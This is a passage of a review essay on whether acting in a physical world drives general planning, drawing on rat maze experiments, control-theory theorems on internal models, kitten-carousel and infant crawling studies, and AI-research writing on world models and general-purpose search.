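# Does acting in a physical world drive general planning? Evidence from animals, language models and robots

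## The question: does acting in the world require planning?

Planning means choosing an action by working out the likely results of several options before taking any of them. Humans do it when they arrange a trip or pick a chess move. Psychologists began asking in the 1930s whether rats in mazes plan too, and researchers have argued ever since about where the ability comes from. One hypothesis is that animals needed to plan because they move, and a moving animal changes what it senses next, lives with the results, and often gets no second try. If so, a system that learns only to predict the next piece of existing text lacks the pressure that produced planning in animals.

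Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues (2026) state a strong form of the view in *NeuroAI and Beyond*, a report on a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers. They hypothesise that embodiment (sensing and acting through a body) is "necessary (but not necessarily sufficient)" for general intelligence. Their main evidence is that the only agents everyone agrees to call intelligent have bodies. This is weak evidence, since all those agents also have cells and a metabolism. Ma and Narayanan (2026) make this objection in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, arguing that a feature shared by all existing cases need not be a requirement.

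Others have used the same loop of moving and sensing to argue the opposite, that acting in the world spares an animal from having to plan. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, recall the roboticist Rodney Brooks's 1991 proposal that the world is its own best model, so a creature in constant contact with it needs no internal copy.

### Three claims that need different evidence

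The idea that acting drives planning contains at least three claims, and they can come apart.

1. The evolutionary claim: natural selection favoured planning because animals act.
2. The developmental claim: each individual has to move for itself in order to learn to plan.
3. The training claim: an artificial neural network that learns without acting will not learn to plan.

Evidence on the evolutionary claim comes from comparing species and habitats and from simulating past encounters. Mugan and MacIver (2020), in *Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators*, simulated prey that had to reach safety while a predator chased them. Some prey repeated routes that had worked before, and others planned ahead. Planning helped a lot on ground that mixed open patches with cover, but repeating old routes worked about as well on bare or very cluttered ground. All the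 prey could move and were in danger, so movement and danger together did not guarantee that planning would help.

Testing the developmental claim requires a different experiment, one that compares individuals of the same species and checks whether those deprived of control over their own movement still learn to plan. Pezzulo, Parr and Friston (2025) assert something close to this claim in *Shared worlds, shared minds*, where they write of organisms that "must learn to plan and act through sensorimotor interaction". The developmental claim could be false even if the evolutionary claim is true, because selection might have put so much of the machinery for planning into the genome that a newborn needs very little practice. Pezzulo and colleagues describe evolution as handing down structures that scaffold individual learning, and the experiment would have to find out how much those structures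 contribute.

One clear counterexample would refute the training claim, at least in its strict form, though it is hard to tell a network that plans from one that only appears to. The claim usually rests on a contrast between passive and active learners. *Active inference goes to school* describes current language models as learning passively, unlike a learner whose own actions shape what it meets next. But how a network gets its data doesn't settle what it computes from them. Pezzulo and colleagues concede that agency may turn out to be unnecessary if the data are large and diverse enough. They still worry that a learner confined to human records can't get past what humans know. That may be right, but a learner with only human knowledge could still use it to plan.

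Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. Finding that savannas favoured foresight in early land animals would not be direct evidence about neural networks. Similarly, a network that learned to plan from text alone would not show that planning evolved in animals for some other reason.

### What "embodiment" bundles together

Part of the dispute is over a word. Fellous and colleagues count a simulated creature as embodied so long as it senses and acts in a loop with its surroundings. Ma and Narayanan reserve the term for presence in physical space. They could watch the same simulated rat learn a simulated maze, agree on every fact, and still disagree about whether embodiment had done anything. It is more useful to list the ingredients:

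- A body: a particular shape with particular sensors and muscles, limits on what it can do, and needs such as food.
- Feedback: the system's actions change what it senses next, and it can use that to correct itself. Engineers call this a closed loop. A system that produces output without seeing the effects runs in open loop.
- Delay: some results of an action show only after further actions.
- Real cost: a loss that the system cannot undo or retry for free, such as injury, spent energy or death.
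- Changing goals: what the animal needs, or where it can get it, differs from what it was last time.

Fellous and colleagues also use "delay" for the lag between sensing and moving, which is a separate matter. A body with slow nerves has to predict where its own arm will be a moment from now. This requires a forward model, which predicts only the sensory results of one's own movements. An animal could have a very good forward model without ever comparing two routes to food.

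Having a body, getting feedback, facing delayed consequences and risking death do not always go together. Plants have bodies, respond to their surroundings and die if things go badly, yet *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses them as its example of organisms that only follow rules of thumb that evolution selected in advance. A chess program can plan, although it has no body and can lose a million games without harm. It does get feedback from its opponent's replies, and a bad move may not be punished until thirty moves later.

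Writers who favour embodiment disagree about which part of it matters. *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) argues that a shortage of calories limited the size of human brains and that physical vulnerability shaped how people plan and avoid risk. It also judges that the strong claim, that no disembodied system can reach general intelligence, goes beyond the evidence. Ma and Narayanan treat survival as just a difficult, long-running goal in a changing environment, which a sufficiently rich digital environment could also pose. They think an agent needs interaction and what they call grounding, a consistent tie between its symbols and something outside them. If they are right, a body isn't necessary, and the argument that acting drives planning has to rest on feedback, delay and changing goals.

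### A worked example: the junction

Suppose an animal repeatedly comes to the same junction. The left path leads out of sight to a hollow tree with 4 units of food, and the right path leads to a stream bank with 2.

The animal needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. "Turn left here" is about the smallest possible policy. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes a policy as *a* ~ π(· | *h*, *g*), where π assigns a probability to each action *a*, given the goal *g* and the history *h* of everything the agent has observed and done.

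A cached policy repeats actions that were rewarded before, without working out what they will lead to. In animals this is usually called habit, and researchers call this kind of learning model-free. The simplest version stores one number per action and, each time the action is taken, moves that number part of the way towards the reward the animal received. *Modeling effects of intrinsic and extrinsic rewards* points out that these numbers record which action has the higher expected reward, but not where the action leads.

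A world model is that missing record, internal information from which one can predict the next state, given the current state and an action. Richens and colleagues define it as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probabilities *P*(*s*′ | *a*, *s*) that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′. Zhu notes that people also apply the term to video generators, learned simulators, and systems that predict observations and actions together. Others use it for a representation of the current state alone. Planning requires a model that predicts what each action would bring about. At the junction, the world model contains the facts that left leads to the tree and right leads to the stream.

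Planning, which the same literature calls model-based choice, runs each option through the world model and compares the results.

Now something empties the tree. The animal happens to see this from a ridge, on its way from somewhere else. A planner arriving at the junction works out that left leads to the tree, that the tree holds nothing, and that right leads to 2 units. It goes right at once. The cached learner has seen the same empty tree, but nothing in its store connects the tree to the act of turning left. As *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* explains, a model-free system can't adjust its policy to a change until it has lived through the consequences. With a learning rate of 0.2, each empty visit takes a fifth off the value of left:

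| Visit after the change | Value of left on arrival | Value of right | Choice | Food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2 | left | 0 |
| 2 | 3.20 | 2 | left | 0 |
| 3 | 2.56 | 2 | left | 0 |
| 4 | 2.05 | 2 | left | 0 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 2 | right | 2 |

That makes four wrong visits, each of which forgoes the 2 units on the right, for a total of 8. (A faster learner would do better here. At a rate of 0.6 the value of left drops to 1.6 after a single empty visit. But that learner would also desert a good tree after one unlucky day.)

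But *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?* describes planning as slow and computationally demanding, and a model-free system as fast and computationally light but wasteful of information. Suppose planning uses *c* units per choice, and the world changes in this way once every *N* choices. Between one change and the next, planning uses *cN* units and saves 8, so it is worthwhile when *cN* is below 8. If *N* is 10, planning is worthwhile when it uses less than 0.8 units per choice, which is two fifths of a meal at the stream. If *N* is 1,000, the limit is 0.008 units, a hundred times lower for the same animal at the same junction.

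Research on how brains divide work between habit and planning describes a similar trade-off. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* reviews an account in which the brain plans when the added accuracy outweighs the time and effort. A clever animal could also act from habit until it noticed a change, then plan once and store the answer, instead of planning at every visit. *N* would then hardly matter, and the hard part would be noticing the change.

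The cost *c* deserves more attention than it gets in the argument over bodies. Ma and Narayanan illustrate their case with an imagined language model that operates on the internet and has to earn a sum of money by a deadline. In a footnote, they assume that its computation costs essentially nothing. Planning is always worthwhile when *c* is zero, but for animals *c* has always been above zero.

If a predator has moved in near the tree and each wrong visit carries a 10% risk of death, an animal that follows habit through all four wrong visits has a 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%, chance of dying. With *N* = 1,000 and *c* = 0.05, planning uses the equivalent of 50 units of food per change, far more than the 8 units it gains. The added danger makes planning worthwhile once the animal's remaining life is worth a little over 120 units, about thirty meals at the full tree. Real consequences therefore widen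 the range of conditions in which planning is worthwhile, by increasing the harm from errors that delay and change make possible. The animal could walk towards whichever food it saw if the tree stood in plain view of the junction, and habit would work perfectly if the tree never emptied, however many predators there were.

The body enters the sum only through *c* and through the animal's need to eat.

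### From one junction to many goals

Made-up arithmetic can't settle what real agents need, but Richens and colleagues have a theorem that points the same way. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, and whose chance of success always comes within a fraction δ of the best possible. From that agent's choices alone, they prove, one can reconstruct the transition probabilities of its environment with an error of at most

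√( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ),

where *P* is the true probability. The method is to offer the agent either-or goals. Which alternative it goes for reveals which it was likelier to achieve, and enough of these choices pin the probability down. For a coin-flip transition and a flawless agent that handles sequences of 51 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.1. For an agent that cares only about the immediate next state, Richens and colleagues prove that its choices fix nothing useful about the environment at all.

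So competence at varied goals with delayed results requires the information in a world model, and the proof assumes nothing about a body or how the agent learned. It does assume that the environment is finite and unchanging, that the agent observes it in full, and that the agent never randomises. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) relaxes the assumptions about observation and randomness, but its reconstruction of the world model is less accurate for randomised agents. The larger limitation is that an agent could have a world model without using it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every goal would satisfy the theorem and contain this information without any planning.

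Unlike the table, a planner can handle a new goal without relearning. Suppose the animal at the junction becomes thirsty. Its cached values concern food, so it has to learn the value of each path for water from scratch. A planner keeps its world model, replaces "food" with "water" as the goal, and goes straight to the stream. A planning procedure that can be pointed at new goals in this way is called general-purpose search, or retargetable search. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022), an essay on an online forum for AI safety research, defines it as a process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. The essay stresses that humans rarely do this by listing whole plans and rejecting the bad ones. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store first looks for a free hour, because time is scarce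 and shops are plentiful, and works out the route later. The search can also use caching, by storing answers to sub-problems that keep coming up.

Humans are the usual proof that a learning process can produce general planning without anyone designing it, which is why the cause matters for AI. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as a blind optimiser that built brains which themselves search for ways to reach goals, and they warn that training neural networks might do the same. They call the comparison "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". If human planning came from acting under delay, changing goals and fatal error, the human example supports forecasts about training with those features, but gives much less support to forecasts about a network that has only predicted text. Thane Ruthenis, a commenter on johnswentworth's essay, argued that unfamiliar problems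 with fatal penalties push agents directly towards generality, and johnswentworth agreed that his own case had left this out. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Vendrov 2022) questions the comparison for a different reason. It argues that evolution had to fit its designs into a small genome, which favours a compact search procedure over many special rules. Standard network training has no such bottleneck, and search would use up some of the fixed amount of computation available to the network. Both accounts weaken the inference from humans to machines, but neither reverses it, because engineers can supply delay, changing goals and a penalty for failure to a system that has no body.

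## 1930–1976: maze experiments and the first theories of control

Two lines of work from before 1980 bear on whether acting well requires a world model. Psychologists studied what rats learned as they found their way through mazes. Control engineers, whose machines mainly sense and correct errors, tried to prove that a good enough controller must contain a model.

### Rats that learned without food

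Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik published the best-known of the maze experiments in 1930. Their maze was a chain of fourteen T-shaped junctions, each with one arm leading onwards and one dead end, and they counted the dead ends each hungry rat entered. Tufts University's *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction* describes three groups of rats. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, one never did, and one found food there only from day 11 onwards.

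Errors in the always-fed group fell steadily, while the never-fed rats kept making many. Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows that errors in the group fed late dropped sharply on day 12, after a single run with food at the end of the maze. Ormrod (2008) notes that these rats then matched and even outperformed the always-fed group. Tolman called this latent learning, meaning learning that doesn't show until the animal has a reason to use it.

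The rival theory held that animals learn connections between a stimulus and a response, and that reward strengthens these connections. If so, the late-fed rats would have learned almost nothing by day 11, and would then have improved as slowly as the always-fed rats had from day 1.

A cached learner like the one at the junction shows why this theory has trouble explaining a sudden drop. Suppose the learner stores a value for each turn and updates it from the value of the next junction. The first food raises only the value of the last turn. The next run passes some of that value back to the thirteenth junction, the run after that to the twelfth, and the first junction changes only on the fourteenth rewarded run. A learner that spread the credit over the whole run at once would be quicker, but it would also credit the wrong turns made on the first rewarded run.

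Stimulus-response theorists replied that leaving the maze was perhaps a mild reward in itself, so the late-fed rats had already formed weak habits by day 11 and food gave them a motive to use them. Consistent with this, Ormrod reports that the rats without food improved somewhat even before any food appeared. This could explain part of the drop. But even on this account, an animal may know more than its performance shows, which was Tolman's main point.

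The experiment is relevant to what drives planning because the rats learned the maze's layout before they found food at the end, so the food can't have made them learn it. They did walk the maze themselves, though, so the result doesn't show whether they would have learned as much if someone had carried them through it.

### The cognitive map

In "Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men" (1948), Tolman proposed that the rats had acquired what he called a cognitive map. He thought the brain was more like a map room, where incoming signals go into a rough map that determines what the animal does, than a telephone exchange that connects incoming signals to outgoing ones, as he wrote that stimulus-response theorists pictured it. He also distinguished narrow maps, which cover one route, from broad ones, which still work when the starting place changes or something blocks the way.

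His evidence included an experiment he published with two colleagues in 1946. Rats learned to cross a round table and follow a winding alley to food. The experimenters then blocked the alley and added a fan of straight paths leading off the table, an arrangement now known as the sunburst maze. According to Public Radio East's *Of Rats and Men* (2013), rats that had learned only rewarded responses should have taken the paths most like the old one, numbers 9 and 10, while rats with a mental map should have taken a path such as number 6, which pointed towards the food. Path 6 was the most popular, although only a little over a third of the rats chose it.

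A lamp also stood near the food, so a rat that had merely learned to head for the lamp would have chosen much the same path. And an animal can find the right direction without a map by keeping a running total of its turns and the distances it travels. This gives it a bearing on the place where it last ate, even if it knows nothing about the ground in between.

*A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a Korean review, argues that textbooks omit the follow-up studies, so readers take Tolman's result as final. It cites Bennett (1996), who thought the concept of a cognitive map was no longer useful, and Benhamou (1996), who wanted researchers to stop assuming that mammals can form such maps. Philosophers and psychologists usually treat Tolman's 1948 paper as his break with behaviourism, the school that explained behaviour without inner representations, but Delmore (2025)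 argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that this reading badly distorts the paper.

The latent-learning result is the stronger of the two, but it is better evidence for a world model than for planning. Counting errors can't show whether a rat at a junction compares the options before it turns. Tolman did describe rats that stopped at a choice point and looked each way in turn, and neuroscientists have since recorded hippocampal activity during such pauses that represents successive positions ahead along the possible paths.

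### Craik's small-scale model

Kenneth Craik, a Cambridge psychologist, described how such a comparison might work in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943). He proposed that an organism carries in its head a small-scale model of the world and of its own possible actions. It would translate the situation into internal symbols, work on them to reach a conclusion, and translate the conclusion back into action or expectation. The model need not look like the thing it represents. One of Craik's examples was Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys that moves in the same pattern as the tide. An organism with such a model could try out several actions internally, pick the best, and react to a danger before it arrived.

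This is planning in almost exactly the modern sense. The model has to include the organism's own possible actions, because a sailor with a model of the tides alone could predict when the water will be high but not what would happen if he set off now.

Craik hypothesized that the brain models its environment, but he had no proof that it needs to. Almost thirty years later, Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*, remarked that people had often suggested this, but only as a possibility. They wanted to use control theory to show that the brain must model its environment.

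### Negative feedback and what it leaves over

Negative feedback means measuring how far something is from its target and pushing the other way. Let *y* be the error, *d* a disturbance that pushes the quantity off target, and *u* the correction, so that

*y* = *u* + *d*.

The simplest controller acts in proportion to the error, with *u* = −*Ky*, where *K* is the gain. Substituting this into *y* = *u* + *d* gives *y* = *d*/(1 + *K*). A gain of 4 leaves an error of *d*/5, so if an open window would cool a room by 10 degrees, the heating leaves it 2 degrees too cold.

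This controller can never remove the error completely, because if the error *y* were zero, the correction *u* would be zero too, and nothing would counteract the cold. Raising the gain shrinks the remaining error (a gain of 99 leaves a hundredth of the disturbance), but real corrections arrive late. If each correction takes effect one step after the measurement, a gain of 4 turns an error of 10 into −30, then 130, then −510. To settle, the controller has to move only part of the way toward the full correction at each step.

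Now let the controller accumulate its errors instead. At each step it keeps its previous correction and subtracts half of the current error:

*u*(next) = *u* − ½*y*.

With a constant disturbance of 10, the error goes 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and on towards zero. Any remaining error changes the correction, so the correction can stop changing only when *y* is exactly zero. The stored correction is then −10, which cancels the disturbance, and the controller keeps applying it even though the error is zero.

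The accumulating controller succeeds because the disturbance is constant and its store, left alone, is also constant. It does worse against anything else:

| Disturbance | Error left by *u* = −4*y* | Error left by accumulating | What removes the error entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, 10 | 2 | 0 | One store that holds its value |
| Rising by 2 each step | Grows by 0.4 each step | 4 | A second store that accumulates the first |
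| A regular wave of height 10 | A wave of height 2 | A wave, whose height depends on the period | A part that oscillates by itself with the same period |

Conant and Ashby pointed out a weakness of all feedback controllers: they can respond only after an error has occurred. In their example, a centre in a cow's brain makes the body generate more heat when the blood cools. But if someone blows ice-cold air past the cow, its blood temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body reacts before the blood cools. They thought that the higher organisms had evolved towards responding to the causes of errors in this way, with feedback as a reserve.

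### The internal model principle

The last column of the table is an example of a general result that Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham published in 1976. They considered linear systems, roughly those in which doubling every input doubles every output. They proved that a controller must meet two conditions to remove the error completely and keep doing so when the parameters of the machinery are slightly off. It must use feedback from the quantity it controls, and the feedback loop must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance. Engineers call this the internal model principle. The condition about parameters is essential, because an engineer who knew that the disturbance was exactly 10 and that the machinery was perfect could fix *u* at −10 and leave out the feedback.

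The controller copies the type of disturbance, such as a constant or a wave of a particular period. The designer builds in this type, and feedback then finds the disturbance's size.

Wonham also produced an abstract version that doesn't depend on linearity. *The Internal Model Principle*, a post on the AI safety site Alignment Forum, explains the reasoning. Suppose the controller receives a signal only when something is off target. Once everything is on target, it receives nothing, so its next state depends only on its present state. Yet the environment keeps changing, and the controller keeps cancelling those changes. Suppose also that two states of the whole system count as different only if the controller eventually behaves differently in them. Each controller state must then correspond to exactly one state of the system, so someone who saw only the controller could work out what the environment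 was doing and would do next.

According to the same explanation, the correspondence runs both ways, so the environment models the controller as much as the controller models the environment. In *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle*, Baltieri, Biehl and colleagues (2025) compare this kind of model with those used in cognitive science, in which an agent has beliefs and revises them as evidence comes in. They show that the control engineers' version is a very simple special case in which observations make no difference to the beliefs. They also find one of the assumptions behind the abstract version hard to motivate.

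### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby's theorem has the bolder title and the weaker content. They take a system *S* whose state varies at random, a regulator *R* that responds to it, and an outcome *Z* that depends on both. In one of their examples a hunter fires at a pheasant: *S* covers the bird and the gun, *R* is what goes on in the hunter's brain, and *Z* is where the shot goes. A good regulator makes the outcome as predictable as possible. They measure this by entropy,

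*H*(*Z*) = −Σ *p*(*z*) log *p*(*z*),

which is zero when the outcome is always the same and grows as the outcomes spread out. The theorem is that the simplest of the best regulators is related to the system by a mapping *h* from *S* to *R*, so that each state of the system gets one fixed response.

To prove this, suppose that in some state the regulator sometimes takes an action that leads to outcome *z*₁ and sometimes one that leads to *z*₂. One outcome must be at least as common overall as the other. Shifting the regulator towards the action that leads to that outcome makes the two probabilities more unequal, which always lowers entropy, so the original regulator can't have been the best. A best regulator therefore produces only one outcome in each state. It may still choose at random between actions that lead to that outcome, but Conant and Ashby consider this unnecessary complexity, and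 removing it leaves one action per state.

*A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2024) works through a small example. The system has three equally likely states, and in one of them the regulator tosses a coin to choose between an action that gives the usual outcome and one that doesn't. The usual outcome then occurs five times in six, so the outcome's entropy is about 0.65 bits. If the regulator always takes the first action in that state, the entropy falls to zero.

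The "model" in the theorem is the mapping *h*. For a room, *h* might map cold weather to heating, mild weather to doing nothing, and hot weather to cooling. This is a lookup table from state to action, or a policy, and it contains no information about what would happen if the heating came on in hot weather. The proof doesn't need that information because it assumes that the regulator observes the state of the system perfectly. Wentworth (2021), who also wrote the essay on general-purpose search as johnswentworth, points out in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* that a regulator that copied its input to its output would count as a model. The 2024 explanation adds that in some set-ups the best regulator does the same thing whatever the state, and that if low entropy were the only criterion, a thermostat that reliably heats the room to 350°F would count as a good regulator.

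Conant and Ashby admitted that other regulators might do just as well without being models, but dismissed these as needlessly complex. So the "every" in the title is wrong even by their own account. They also claimed that a successful and efficient brain must learn by forming models of its environment, but this doesn't follow. Their argument shows only that such a brain has no reason to vary its response when the situation is the same, which would also be true of an animal that acted purely from habit.

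### Repairs

Later writers have tried to extend the theorem so that it requires the regulator to have a real model of the system. A first step is to let the regulator see only some evidence about the system. Wentworth shows that a regulator that maximises expected utility, and does not vary its responses needlessly, responds the same way to any two pieces of evidence that imply the same probabilities for the system's state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves the corresponding result for regulators that minimise entropy. Such a regulator behaves as if it first estimated the state and then acted on the estimate. But, as the post notes, the result concerns only behaviour, and a lookup table from evidence to actions would behave identically.

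Wentworth's second repair does constrain what the regulator stores internally. Information now arrives in two rounds, and the regulator acts only after the second. It must store what it needs from the first round, using as little information as possible. The second round determines which of many "games" the regulator is playing. If the games are varied enough that any difference in what the first round implies about the system matters in at least one of them, then what the regulator stores must be equivalent to the full set of probabilities for the system's state, given the first round.

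Suppose an animal learns in the morning whether there is food in the tree, whether there is water in the stream, and whether there is a predator on the ridge. It finds out only in the evening whether it needs food, water or a safe place to sleep. If it always needed food, it would only have to remember whether there is food in the tree. Since it may need any of the three, it must remember all three facts, which means telling eight possible situations apart instead of two.

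This is the most instructive of the repairs, because it identifies what forces a regulator to keep a model: a gap between learning and acting, goals that change in the meantime, and a limited memory. None of these requires a body, though animals face all of them. The assumptions are strong, since no real animal is perfectly optimal or perfectly economical with memory. And the store contains an estimate of how things stand, which may not include how they would respond to an action. (The theorem of Richens and colleagues on agents with many goals does recover the effects of actions.)

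By contrast, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, make hardly any assumptions and use "model" in a different sense. They call an agent a good regulator if there is a set of acceptable joint states of agent and environment that the pair never leaves once inside. They prove that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently in response to sensory input.

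A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose the room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one degree per step when it is off, and the thermostat turns the heater off at a reading of 24 and on at a reading of 20. Once the system settles into this cycle, the room is always between 20 and 23 degrees when the heater is on and between 21 and 24 when it is off. An observer can therefore treat "on" as the belief that the room is between 20 and 23 degrees. After each reading, the belief assigned to the thermostat's next state is also true.

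A commenter on the generalised theorem had objected that a thermostat regulates a room well without modelling anything. Virgo and colleagues hold that it does have a model, but possibly not one worth talking about. Their extreme case is a doorstop, which holds the door just by being there. Under the theorem, an observer can credit the doorstop with a belief that never changes. They place a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue, at the other end. Because the theorem covers every regulator, having a model in this sense doesn't distinguish a detective from a doorstop. Most animals and robots presumably lie somewhere between the two, and the theorem doesn't show where.

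### From control to planning

The accumulating controller shows that accurate control can require a kind of model, but a model that is useful for control isn't necessarily useful for planning. Thobani argues in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle* that both the good regulator theorem and the internal model principle define "internal model" so broadly that the term includes systems that don't use one. In Thobani's view, a proper model makes predictions that represent things in the target system and that the agent can use.

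The accumulating controller fails this test. If someone reverses its lever, so that *y* = −*u* + *d*, the same rule drives the error from 10 to 15, then 22.5, then 33.75, and on without limit. The controller has a good model of the disturbance but no information about the effects of its own actions, only a built-in assumption that pushing down reduces the error. Craik's organism, whose model includes its own possible actions, could have noticed the reversal and then worked out that pushing the other way was better.

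A theorem that linked control to planning would also have to show that the system searches. *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* describes the result that Wentworth and others hoped for, which is that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small set of states very probably has an internal world model and a search process. Nobody had proved this when the essay appeared. *Seven Ways to Improve the Internal Model Principle* considers whether Wonham's theorem could be adapted to prove even the part about the world model, and finds that this is far from straightforward.

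## Since 1963: must an individual move itself to learn to plan?

Tolman's rats walked through their maze themselves, so his experiment didn't test how much an animal learns when something else moves it. In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein published an experiment that compared walking kittens to kittens that an apparatus carried. Writers often cite it as evidence that an individual must move itself for its mind to develop properly.

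### The kitten carousel

Held and Hein kept most of their ten pairs of kittens in darkness until they were old enough for the apparatus. Each pair spent three hours a day in a lit drum with striped walls, at opposite ends of a beam that turned on a central post. One kitten wore a harness and could walk about. The other sat in a small gondola, which a linkage moved whenever the first kitten walked or turned. Both kittens therefore saw much the same moving scene, but only the walking kitten controlled it.

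Held and Hein then put the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a surface just beneath it on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens always stepped down on the shallow side, while the passive ones chose either side about equally often. Only the active kittens stretched out their paws when someone lowered them towards a surface. But after 48 hours of running about in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the tests too.

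In *Rediscovering Richard Held*, Bermejo, Hüg and Di Paolo (2020) describe a follow-up in which each kitten used one eye while it walked and the other while the apparatus carried it. With the "walking" eye open, a kitten avoided the deep side and reached out its paws correctly. With the other eye open, the same kitten failed both tests. General timidity or sluggishness therefore can't explain the failures. Neither can an inability to plan, because a kitten that could work out the results of its options wouldn't lose that ability when it switched eyes. The deficit was in linking what a particular eye saw to what the legs should do, which is much closer to a forward model than to planning. None of the tests required a kitten to choose between routes or work towards a goal it couldn't see.

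Critics have questioned even the narrower conclusion about vision. *Where Is the Action in Perception?* recounts the objection that the passive kittens may have seen what the active ones saw but not yet learned to connect it to motor commands. The psychologist Richard Walk and his colleagues suspected that the passive kittens were bored. Working with kittens that couldn't walk, they had some watch toy cars race and let others drive a go-cart by lifting their heads to close a switch. Both groups could later tell the deep side of the cliff from the shallow side, unlike kittens that had as much light but less to attend to. Bermejo and colleagues point out that these kittens were passive only in that they didn't walk. They could still move their heads and follow what interested them.

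Held's group found a similar dependence on movement in adults wearing prisms that shifted the scene sideways. The adults learned to correct for the shift when they walked, but not when someone pushed them in a wheelchair, and not even when they moved it themselves. Other laboratories had trouble reproducing such results, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. By the 1970s most researchers had come to think that moving oneself helps with this kind of learning but isn't essential.

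### Crawling and the hidden toy

Tests of human infants are more relevant to planning, because babies start to crawl in the second half of their first year, at about the age when they get better at finding hidden objects. In the standard task, an experimenter hides a toy in place A and lets the baby find it there a few times, then hides it in place B while the baby watches. Babies of eight or nine months often reach for A again.

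The error looks very much like the cached policy at the junction, because the baby repeats the reach that worked before. To avoid it, a baby has to remember where an unseen toy is and hold back a practised movement. Planning needs both abilities, but it also requires comparing the results of different actions, which the task doesn't test. Some babies may also misunderstand the game, since babies make the error much less often when the experimenter communicates less with them.

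*The role of locomotion in psychological development* (Anderson, Campos and colleagues, 2013) reviews the evidence linking this skill to crawling. Kermoian and Campos tested 8.5-month-old babies with a three-second delay between hiding and search. Of the babies who had spent at least nine weeks crawling on hands and knees or moving about in a wheeled walker, 76% searched correctly in place B, compared with 13% of those who had never moved about by themselves.

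Comparing babies of the same age rules out age as the explanation, but early crawlers might be early developers in general. Bai and Bertenthal's study of 33-week-olds helps separate crawling from general maturity. They hid an object under one of two coloured cups and then moved the baby round to the other side of the table. Babies who crawled on hands and knees found the object on 72% of first trials, against 25% for babies who couldn't crawl. When the experimenters turned the table instead, the groups did equally well. Babies who were simply more mature ought to have done better in both versions, but the crawlers did better only when their own position changed, which is what crawling gives them practice in.

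Babies who crawled on their bellies succeeded on only 30% of trials in Bai and Bertenthal's study. In Kermoian and Campos's study, even after several weeks of practice, they did no better than babies who couldn't move about. Kermoian and Campos suggested that belly crawling takes so much effort that the baby has no attention left for the surroundings. If so, moving oneself helps only when the baby notices what is around it.

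Each month, experimenters tested seven infants with spina bifida, a spinal cord defect that delays crawling. The infants found the toy on 14% of trials before they could crawl and 64% afterwards. They started crawling at ages from 8.5 to 13.5 months, so the improvement followed crawling rather than a particular age, although every infant was also a little older in the later tests.

Even so, Anderson and colleagues accept that nobody had shown that crawling causes the improvement in search. To show that, researchers would have to randomly choose which babies get to move themselves. They had already done this for wariness of heights, by giving some babies who couldn't yet crawl a motorised cart that they steered with a joystick. These babies' heart rates differed more between the deep and shallow sides of a visual cliff than those of babies without a cart. So controlling one's own movement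 causes wariness of heights. The same experiment on searching for hidden objects was still under way when Anderson and colleagues wrote.

Infants may also develop spatial skill without crawling. In *How Crawling and Manual Object Exploration are Related to the Mental Rotation*, Schwarzer, Freitag and Schum (2013) showed 48 nine-month-olds a video of a rotating object and then its mirror image. The crawlers looked longer at the mirror image, a sign that they noticed the difference. Among the babies who couldn't crawl, the result depended on how much they handled toy blocks. Better motor skills also change how caregivers treat an infant, and so what information the infant gets from them, according to the 2026 review *Moving, Seeing, Hearing, Smelling and Tasting*.

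An experiment by Foreman and colleagues in 1990 comes nearest to separating the effect of walking from the effect of choosing where to go. Children aged four to six learned where objects were in a large room, and later had to retrieve them. Some walked between the objects freely, and some walked while an adult led them. Others sat in a wheelchair, and either went where the adult pushed them or told the adult where to go. The children who walked freely and those who gave directions from the wheelchair did best, so choosing where to go helped more than walking did.

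A difference between the two tasks explains why this seems to conflict with Held's adults, who moved their own wheelchairs and still failed to adapt to the prisms. Recalibrating the eyes to the legs may well require using the legs, whereas learning the layout of a room requires knowing where one is going and why, which a person can get by deciding on the route.

### Children who have never crawled or walked

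If crawling were necessary for spatial skill, children who can't crawl should lack it. The best evidence comes from children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that destroys the spinal nerve cells that drive the muscles but largely spares the brain. *Self-locomotion and spatial language and spatial cognition* (Oudgenoeg-Paz and Rivière, 2014) reports three studies of children with the disease who had never crawled, walked or driven a powered wheelchair. Each study compared them with healthy children of the same age, who had been moving about for a year or more.

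| Children with the disease | Task | Result against healthy children |
|---|---|---|
| 12, aged 21–36 months | Find an object under one of several cups after the tray turns through 180° | No difference |
| 14, aged 20–36 months | Find an object after hidden movements among three places | Significantly better |
| 12, aged 24–37 months | Understand and use words for spatial relations | Equal in understanding, better in use |

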